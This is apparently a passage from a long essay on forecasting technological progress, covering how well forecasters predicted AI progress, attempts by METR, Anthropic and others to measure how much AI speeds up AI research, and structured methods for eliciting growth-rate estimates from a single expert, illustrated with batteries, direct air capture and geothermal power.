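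Experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. But when the same survey asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, superforecasters said 2028 and experts said 2030.

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters were the most pessimistic, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. He also explained the errors in his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, as a careful forecaster might when unsure whether the trend had changed.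 He had also overlooked that, when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

Some forecasts of AI progress were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that at the start of 2025 a different group's median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. But on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and the good results are for the median of many people's forecasts.

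The superforecaster Dan Mayland's reasoning shows how a generalist can use a specialist's statement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that his company might be a year and a half from a solution, and this remark influenced Mayland most. He had to judge whether it was hype, and gave it substantial weight without accepting the date. OpenAI's solution came about 20 months after the remark.

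Mayland instead relied on the trend to forecast driverless taxis' share of American ride-hailing trips. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, and he assumed it would double each year, to 2.2% in 2027. The median expert forecast 7.3%, which would require it to triple each year. Mayland thought the experts were applying the pace of AI research to a business that also needs factories and permits and has to expand city by city.

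Hassabis's remark is easy to remember because it proved nearly right. Todd's broader comparison suggests that leaders of AI companies usually expected developments a little too soon, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

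## Estimates of AI speed-up by the people who use it

AI companies now use AI to build its successors, so a forecast of AI progress depends partly on how much current models speed up research. Forecasters call this speed-up uplift. An uplift of 2 means that someone using AI gets twice as much done in the same time as they would without it. The obvious people to ask are the engineers and researchers who use the models every day. Estimating uplift seems easier than predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because it concerns their own current work.

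In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) chose coding uplift as their favourite way to forecast when AI will replace a company's programmers. They subtract one from the uplift to isolate AI's contribution, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend to the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median estimate of present uplift as 2, based partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, with a lower bound of about 1.04.

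This method is very sensitive to errors at the low end. When uplift rises from 1.04 to 2, the part above 1 grows 25-fold, from 0.04 to 1. That takes 4.6 doublings, or 2.3 years of progress if it doubles every six months. A forecaster who takes the starting figure from staff therefore needs to know how well people judge their own uplift.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR knows of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that both asked people how much AI sped them up and measured the effect on the same work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for the tasks that suited it.

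"Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity" (METR, 2025) compared how long developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers one of 38%.

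| Estimate or measurement | Change in time with AI | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning researchers' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 |
| Measured from August 2025, returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 |
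| Measured from August 2025, new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 |

The developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 / 0.84), and their estimates barely changed after they did the work. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Daily practice doesn't provide the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The figures are averages, so they show that the group shared a bias but not how far off any one developer was.

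METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 because models had improved greatly since the first. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both results are consistent with no effect. METR's post calls the first result a "speedup of -18%", but the minus sign means that tasks took less time, not that developers slowed down.

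METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

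Such choices can hide most of the uplift. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 50. If the developer submits only the five that take nine hours, the measured reduction is 10%.

The trial had other problems. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found. The developers' reluctance to give up AI is only weak evidence of this, since those in the first trial also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

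A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is the gain from one model to a later one on a single task, so it can't show the total uplift over working by hand. But a forecaster can use repeated comparisons of this kind to estimate how fast uplift is growing, and nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI.

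### Faster work and more valuable work

People can also report their speed correctly and still mislead a forecaster, because AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher's weekly analysis takes 40 hours by hand and 30 with AI. The researcher uses the spare ten hours to make five interactive charts with AI, which nobody would have made without it because each would have taken 20 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 140 hours by hand instead of 40, so the speed gain is 3.5-fold. But if each chart is worth only as much as two hours of the old analysis, the week's output is worth 50 hours of that analysis, a 1.25-fold gain in value.

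Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median reported gain was threefold for speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR considers value closer to what matters for research progress. In principle, the gain in value can exceed the gain in speed if AI makes possible important work that nobody could do before.

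One of the value questions also covered other years. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the uplift of 1.25 that developers in the first trial mistakenly perceived at about the same time, although that trial measured time rather than value and involved different people.

The respondents recalled 54% growth in uplift over the previous year but expected only 25% over the year to 2027. Under the AI Futures rule, the remainder (uplift minus 1) had grown from 0.3 to 1. Another year at that rate would take it to 3.3, an uplift of 4.3 rather than the 2.5 they forecast. This looks like trend damping, though medians can't show whether the same people gave the high recollections and the low forecasts. A forecaster who extended the respondents' account of the past would get very different dates from one who adopted their forecast.

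METR found reasons to doubt the largest answers when it examined the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. Another seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value.

METR's staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the first trial made the staff's estimates more accurate, but the staff may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. The survey didn't measure actual gains, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to reply.

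### Surveys inside Anthropic

Staff at AI companies use the newest models and do the research that forecasters care about. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700% (an uplift of 1.3x to 8x).

The AI Futures rule gives a remainder of 0.3 for the lowest answer and 7 for the highest. At the growth rate implied by METR's survey for the year to March 2026, the remainder would take 2.6 years to grow from 0.3 to 7. Much of this spread may reflect real differences, since people in one company do different jobs. If an engineer correctly reports working eight times as fast, a forecaster who uses that figure for the whole company can still be badly wrong.

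In its review of the report, METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a negative one. METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

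Staff later reported much higher uplift. A survey in spring 2026 put typical uplift at about 4. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November staff were informally reporting about 12 from the company's internal models.

### An estimate from merged code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift without asking staff how much faster they felt. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared programs. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

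Y = c^β × n^(1−β),

where c is the amount of code, n is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI helps only with code and c rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, that is 2.8.

The eightfold rise is a measurement, but the assumption that coding takes half of researchers' time is roughly the middle of what people thought reasonable when Kwa asked them. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3. The estimate therefore still depends on judgement, but people can judge how they divide their time more easily than how fast they would work without AI, and time records could replace that judgement.

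Kwa then varied how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, and the estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 for most plausible values. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will move many hours from coding to that work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast for them to still produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output.

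The greater weakness is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by that factor leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI also helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also be writing programs they barely need, or coding more because it has become fun. But the calculation leaves out other work that AI probably helps with. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

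The staff's estimate of a 4-fold uplift in their labour is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said at the time. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computation to the power 0.45. By that formula, an uplift of 4 in labour alone would make research 2.1 times as fast. But in April 2026 Anthropic said that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. An uplift of 2.5 would make research 1.7 times as fast, which fits that statement better. Either the staff overstated their uplift or labour matters less than the formula assumes.

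### What METR measured at Anthropic and what it judged

The fullest check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also lists staff surveys among the evidence.

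The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale of capability. METR compared the index's growth after October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Finding | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's scores, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Measured |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured |
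| The same with other developers' models included | 1.4 times | Measured |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Judged |
| AI's share of the current acceleration | Perhaps 80% | Judged |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Even the measured figures concern tasks with clear answers, so they may not apply to messier work.

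The judged figures are harder to check. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, notes that this includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that training computation hadn't grown faster than before. However, Tadepalli (*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, 2026) points out that researchers also need computation for experiments, and that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experimental computation doubles the pace of research, while doubling labour alone raises it only 1.5-fold. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

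Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress would require making each researcher far more than twice as productive. Training computation also contributes to progress, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

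Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that staff report, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the match is weaker support than it looks, because each step of the calculation has a wide range, and Cotra accepts that the answer could be much higher or lower. The two figures may also measure different things. Cotra's 10 means that researchers do ten days of all their work, including thinking and reading, in each calendar day. METR's survey suggests that people asked about uplift tend to think of how long their tasks would have taken by hand, which can give a much larger number for the same gain in research.

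### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR published the assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to bring their forecasts forward. They first turned METR's two judgements into one number, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The speed-up due to AI would be 1.4-fold if AI accounted for only half of the doubling, and 1.2-fold if it accounted for 80% of a 1.3-fold acceleration.

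They then kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for reaching a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in these futures was February 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best of them work without AI. The median date moved later when they also required the speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

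The result depends on how firmly one assumes a speed-up of 1.7, which was unlikely under their own model. A forecaster who allowed for METR's full range would keep more of the scenarios with slower progress and get a later date.

Lifland and colleagues also used simpler methods. One extrapolated the uplift that staff reported and reached the same milestone in mid-2028. That was the latest date from the simpler methods, most of which gave 2027, even though they warned that self-reports may be too optimistic.

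Discounting what staff say can bring the forecast forward if they overstated their uplift in 2025 but not in 2026. Another method, which related uplift to the capability index, gave December 2027 if the staff's figures over time were accurate, and July 2027 if AI had contributed nothing meaningful a year earlier and the whole speed-up had come since. In the second case, uplift grew faster to reach the same present level, so the trend reaches the milestone sooner.

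### Records that only insiders have

Staff can also report things that don't depend on imagining a world without AI, and the most valuable of these may be the existence and scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.7-fold, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9-fold. The internal models also made it much harder to argue, as one could from public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

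Kaplan's training record, which includes unreleased models, is a similar case. Kaplan also reported that outsiders tend to overestimate Anthropic's computation. This matters when they try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, as Ho and colleagues did. If outsiders overstate computation by the same factor every year, their estimate of its growth is still correct. But if the overstatement rises from twofold to fourfold in a year, they will attribute to computation a doubling that came from better methods. An employee with access to the training logs can correct this error without being good at forecasting.

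Insiders' estimates were also closer to the recent pace than those of many outsiders. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. An earlier analysis, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2, since engineering is one of several inputs. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic put its own speed-up at 1.5 times or more. If METR is right, Anthropic's estimate was better, but Anthropic had data that the others lacked, and METR drew on much of the same data.

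A company's public statements may leave out its doubts. Brinsa describes an example in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could not tell from that sentence how close the estimate was to two. In the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

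METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of other people's work, because they may be less biased than staff are about their own. They would still have to imagine the work without AI. An engineer who reports an uplift of 12 is comparing work with and without AI from memory, but can use the team's records to count how many experiments the team ran last month and how many AI completed without help.

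## How to question one expert about a rate

AI researchers put the same event 17 or 34 years away depending on how the question was worded, so a forecaster who consults one engineer should plan the questions carefully. Few experts already have a probability in mind for each possible rate. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, cite Winkler's 1967 argument that questioning partly shapes what an expert believes. Most experiments on question formats scored people individually and then averaged the scores, so they show what helps a typical person, and a particular engineer may benefit more or not at all.

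### Defining the quantity

The forecaster must first define exactly what the engineer will estimate. Decision analysts use Howard's clarity test, which a quantity passes if everyone could agree on its true value once the forecast date has passed. "Battery prices in 2035" fails because it leaves open whether to price cells or packs and whether to adjust for inflation. A version that passes is "the average price of lithium-ion packs for cars in 2035, in 2025 dollars per kilowatt-hour, according to a named annual survey".

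*Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, describes a trade-off in choosing which measure to ask an expert about. Decision-makers usually want a broad one, such as the cost of electricity, but that depends on both economics and engineering, and one person may not understand both well. Narrow technical measures suit an engineer better, but the forecaster then has to ask about many of them.

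The engineer also needs to know what to assume about outside conditions, such as funding and policy. Among the energy elicitations that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 21 specified the public research budget and five let the experts guess it. In *Expert Insights into Future Trajectories*, Abegg, Clulow and colleagues (2024) asked 34 specialists in carbon removal to estimate costs under two policy scenarios from the International Energy Agency. An estimate of 20% a year with continued funding and 12% without it gives the forecaster more information than a single estimate of 16%.

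### Two private answers, then the data

The engineer should give an estimate before seeing the trend forecast, because otherwise the forecaster may count the trend twice. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the engineer's estimate gets 31% of the weight, so the trend of 0.30 log points a year and the engineer's private estimate of 0.20 combine to give 0.269. If the engineer sees the trend first and says 0.25 out of deference, the result is 0.285, and the engineer's own opinion has only half the influence it should.

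Seeing other estimates often makes people more accurate. In an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people guessed the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's guesses for each and guessed again. Their average error fell from 91 to 76. An engineer who sees the trend may also give a more accurate answer, but that improvement doesn't help a forecaster who already has the trend.

If there is time, the forecaster should ask for the private estimate twice and average the answers. Herzog and Hertwig had people make an estimate, imagine that it was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, about three-fifths of the 7 points gained by averaging with another person's answer.

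Waiting before asking the same question again also helps. Vul and Pashler found that averaging two answers from the same person reduced the error by 6% when the second came immediately and by 16% when it came three weeks later. The participants didn't expect a second test, so Wintle and colleagues doubt that they had learned the answers in the meantime.

In the same example, cutting the engineer's typical error by 16% would lower it from 0.10 log points to 0.084, and would lower the error of the final forecast from 0.056 to 0.052. The gain is small but requires only a second conversation. It may be smaller still if the engineer believes the company's roadmap, because they will probably still believe it three weeks later. A second engineer from another firm might not share that error.

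After the private answers, the forecaster shows the engineer the past data on a logarithmic plot, without a fitted line, and asks them to continue it. Veen, Egberts and colleagues used software for a similar task in *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models* (2020). They asked 14 nurses and psychologists at Dutch burn centres how children's symptoms of post-traumatic stress change in the year after a burn. Each expert drew the course of symptoms for ten imaginary children, and the software displayed the average line. Experts could accept the line or change their drawings. They then gave the lowest and highest plausible slopes, saw the probabilities these implied, and could revise these answers too.

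This method obtains a slope from people who may find it hard to state one. A battery engineer could draw several possible paths for the price, and the forecaster could calculate yearly rates from them. But even after careful questioning, the burn experts were individually confident and disagreed about whether symptoms rise or fall. Their combined answer was closer to questionnaire data from the children than almost any individual's. A forecaster who had interviewed only one of the 14 would have had a precise-looking slope without knowing that other experts expected the opposite.

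Finally, the forecaster asks for the rate again and records all the answers and the engineer's reasons for any change. If the engineer noticed that a shortage had raised prices in the last two years of data, the new answer contains information. If the engineer only says that the past data look convincing, the forecaster should combine the private answer with the trend.

### Asking for a range

Forecasters often ask for percentiles, such as the rate that progress has only a 10% chance of exceeding. They can also name a rate and ask how likely progress is to exceed it. Of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues list, 46% used only percentiles, 36% only probabilities and 18% both. Using both takes longer but exposes contradictions. If an engineer gives progress a 10% chance of exceeding 30% a year, then ten minutes later puts that chance at 25%, the range isn't ready to use.

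Wintle and colleagues report that people are much more overconfident in 90% ranges than in 50% ranges, because they give ranges of similar width whatever confidence level they are asked for. Budescu and Du found that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide.

Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts choose their own confidence level. In their four-step format, experts give the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and the chance that the range contains the truth. In three studies, each with 21 to 34 experts, participants predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but better than in most earlier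 work. The four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with a format that fixed the confidence level in advance, but the uncertainty range was 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be negligible.

To compare ranges, the forecaster has to convert them to one confidence level. The usual rule is

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C,
upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C,

where L, U and B are the lowest, highest and best values, C is the engineer's confidence and S is the level the forecaster wants. Suppose an engineer gives 8%, 30% and 18% a year, with 60% confidence. The 80% range is then 4.7% to 34%. If the engineer's uncertainty follows a bell curve, each side should stretch by a factor of 1.52 instead of 1.33, which gives about 3% to 36%. As *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* points out, converting ranges adds noise to answers that are already noisy. The forecaster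 can reduce the problem by reading the new range back to the engineer and asking whether it seems right.

The four-step format asks for the limits before the best guess so that people won't set the limits too close to their guess. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this order in three experiments with 550 members of the public. Giving the limits first made best guesses slightly more accurate overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of nine comparisons. The order had no significant effect on the ranges. Ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time contained it, on average, between 62% and 67% of the time. These results make it less likely that the order of questions explains the experts' overconfidence in the British pandemic survey.

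In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were also unusable because they were incomplete or contradictory, for instance with a best guess outside the range. An interviewer can catch such problems immediately.

Instead of asking for limits, the questioner can divide all the possible values into intervals and ask for the probability of each, as in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). An engineer might give a 5% chance to no progress or a decline, 20% to growth of up to 10% a year, 40% to 10–20%, 25% to 20–30% and 10% to anything faster. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, the 80% range is 2.5% to 30%. Participants who had used this format also considered more values when they later gave ordinary 90% ranges.

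People are also better at judging a range than at producing one. Winman and colleagues found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated the chance that a given range contained the answer. Once the private answers are on record, the forecaster can ask the engineer how likely progress is to fall within the trend forecast's range. If the trend forecast gives a 68% chance of improvement between 10-fold and 39-fold over ten years and the engineer gives 40%, they should discuss what the engineer thinks could push progress outside that range.

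Researchers also use the four-step format in the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts answer privately, discuss everyone's answers and then answer privately again. The organisers average the final answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) found that the pooled answers almost always beat individual ones. Discussion also helped, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

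A forecaster with only one engineer can't pool answers, but can supply some of the disagreement other experts would have provided by asking the engineer why the answer might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues found in 1980 that asking for such reasons improved people's calibration. A forecaster who plans to score the engineer on test questions should ask them in the same format.

### Checking that the answers agree

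An engineer's estimates of the yearly rate of progress, the doubling time and a future level of performance should all describe the same path. The forecaster can ask for them at different points in the interview and convert each to a yearly rate to check that they agree.

| Question | Answer | Yearly rate implied | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will it improve each year? | 25% | 25% | 9.3-fold |
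| How long will it take to double? | 4 years | 19% | 5.7-fold |
| What level will it reach in ten years? | 500 | 17% | 5-fold |

The mismatch could be an arithmetic error. At 25% a year, performance would reach 931, and someone who underestimates compounding could easily say 500. Or the engineer may expect progress to slow. Growth of 25% for four years and just under 13% for the next six also leads to 500. Even then, the engineer's estimate of the doubling time would be too long, since performance would double in just over three years.

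The forecaster should show the engineer the table and ask which answer to change, rather than just average the three rates. If the engineer expects a slowdown, the forecaster can ask when it will start and what will cause it, and add a question about the level in five years.

Good evidence suggests that making related answers consistent can improve them. Mandel and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people gave four related probabilities for each problem, and the researchers adjusted these to obey the rules of probability. The adjustment improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, much more than changing the order of the questions did. The gain may be different for growth rates, because the three answers can agree perfectly and still rest on the same mistaken belief about the technology.

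### Splitting the rate into its sources

Moore divided chip progress into its causes, and an interview can usefully do the same. The engineer lists the causes of past improvement, estimates how much each contributed, and says which are near a limit.

Log points make the calculation easy because contributions can simply be added. Suppose performance per dollar has grown by 0.20 log points a year, with 0.08 from larger factories, 0.07 from thinner layers of material and 0.05 from cheaper ingredients. The engineer thinks thinner layers can provide at most another 1.5-fold gain, or 0.41 log points. At the present pace, that gain would be used up in just under six years. If the other sources continue at their present rates, the ten-year total is 1.71 log points instead of 2.0, so performance per dollar improves 5.5-fold instead of 7.4-fold.

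An engineer who inferred that progress would halve just because the layers can't get much thinner would forecast only a 2.7-fold improvement. The limit was real in both cases, but the calculation shows that it gives little reason to expect progress to halve.

The forecaster should also ask what might replace a source of progress that runs out. The past trend includes earlier replacements, so an engineer who lists only the sources about to run out will tend to be too pessimistic. It helps to ask when people in the field last expected progress to stop, and what happened next.

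### Asking about the design instead of the rate

Engineers can often describe a machine better than they can predict its price. *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture* (Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen, 2024) develops a forecasting method that uses such descriptions. Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, and there are too few plants to measure an experience rate. Other researchers had borrowed rates from technologies such as solar power, which may behave quite differently.

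Sievert and colleagues divided each type of plant into components and asked experts to rate how complex each component's design was and how much it needed customising. They then gave each component the experience rates measured for mature technologies with similar ratings, so the experts never had to name a rate. Finally, they ran simulations with different rates to produce a range of future costs.

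The two ratings, complexity and customisation, come from *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020), which compares 12 low-carbon technologies. IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, explains that highly complex technologies improve slowly because they are very hard to simulate or test in a laboratory. Customisation slows progress because builders have fewer chances to repeat the same design. Malhotra and Schmidt caution that researchers measure both characteristics in different ways and need to understand how those measures differ.

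Sievert and colleagues checked the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the check covered only three technologies, and the researchers already knew their history. Wide ranges also overlap with actual costs more easily than narrow ones.

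The ranges for direct air capture were wide. At a capacity of a billion tonnes a year, the central estimates for three designs were between 341 and 374 dollars per tonne, but the 90% range for one of them was 230 to 835 dollars.

Working by component also shows why a rate may slow. Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped* gives compressors as an example of a mature part that manufacturers can't feasibly make much cheaper. Suppose such parts make up 40% of a plant's cost and become 5% cheaper with each doubling of capacity, while newer parts make up 60% and become 20% cheaper. The plant's cost falls by 14% at the first doubling. After ten doublings, the mature parts make up most of the cost, and the next doubling cuts it by only 8%. A forecaster who used 14% throughout would expect the cost to fall to 22% of its starting level after ten doublings,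 but it would fall only to 30%.

### What the geothermal experts could explain

Geothermal power shows how far direct forecasts can differ from the historical record. Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) compiled data on all 514 geothermal plants that came online over about seventy years, 206 of them with known costs. They estimated a global experience rate of −20%, with a 90% range from −41.2% to −2.6%, which means that costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. The International Energy Agency's 2024 report, which drew on expert elicitation, projected that costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035.

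An 80% fall over three doublings would require an experience rate of 42%, higher than the 34% that one study found for solar panels. Over seven doublings it would require only 21%. New kinds of geothermal plant have very little capacity so far, and it could double many times by 2035. The old plants' record therefore doesn't rule out the projection, though meeting it would require a very different rate of learning from the industry's so far.

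The researchers also interviewed 51 geothermal experts, whose answers helped explain why costs had risen. Developers had used the best sites first. Rock and water conditions differ between sites, so a team can't simply repeat its last design. Much drilling skill stays with local crews, and one expert said a crew needs two years to become fully effective. Regulations also vary from place to place. A local oil and gas industry can supply useful skills.

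Geology varies so much between countries that an engineer's experience of costs depends heavily on where they worked. The estimated experience rate was 18% in the United States, though with only 70% confidence that it is above zero, compared with −36% in Indonesia and −53% in New Zealand. An American engineer could correctly report falling costs at home and a New Zealander rising ones, giving a forecaster opposite ideas of where global costs are heading. Asking each of them why costs changed would reveal the difference in geology.

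Eleven experts also rated the existing technology and two newer ones: enhanced systems, which fracture the rock to let water through, and closed-loop systems, which circulate fluid through sealed wells. Scores run from 1 to 3, and higher scores suggest slower learning.

| Type of plant | Complexity of project design | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing (hydrothermal) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
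| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The researchers concluded that neither new type is likely to become cheaper quickly worldwide, though costs may fall faster in places with favourable conditions. With so few raters and such small differences, the scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. The interviews also dealt with explaining known costs, which is easier than predicting them. The paper mistakenly recommends higher experience rates for difficult regions, when its argument supports lower ones.

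### Adding someone who knows the market

An experience rate has to be combined with a forecast of production, which depends on subsidies, permits and demand, and an engineer may be the wrong person to ask about those. One proposed remedy is to alternate between questioning technical experts and people who understand policy and technology adoption. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those given no help. Wider ranges should help people who are overconfident, but they don't show that the central forecasts improved.

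A forecaster with only one engineer can ask the engineer how costs fall as production grows, and ask a market specialist how fast production will grow. Suppose the engineer expects costs to fall by 18% with each doubling of production, and the specialist expects production to double every two years if subsidies continue and every five years if they end. After ten years, the cost would be 37% of today's level with subsidies and 67% without them. The specialist, rather than the engineer, can then estimate the chance that subsidies will continue.

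### Model questions

An interview with a battery engineer could use these questions, with the plot kept out of sight until the sixth:

1. When you talk about the price of a battery, do you mean the cell or the whole pack, and in which year's dollars?
2. Assume that research spending stays at today's level. What are the lowest and highest realistic prices for a pack in 2035, and what is your best guess?
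3. Out of 100 forecasts like this one, in how many would you expect the price to end up inside your range?
4. By what percentage will the price fall each year, and how long will it take to halve?
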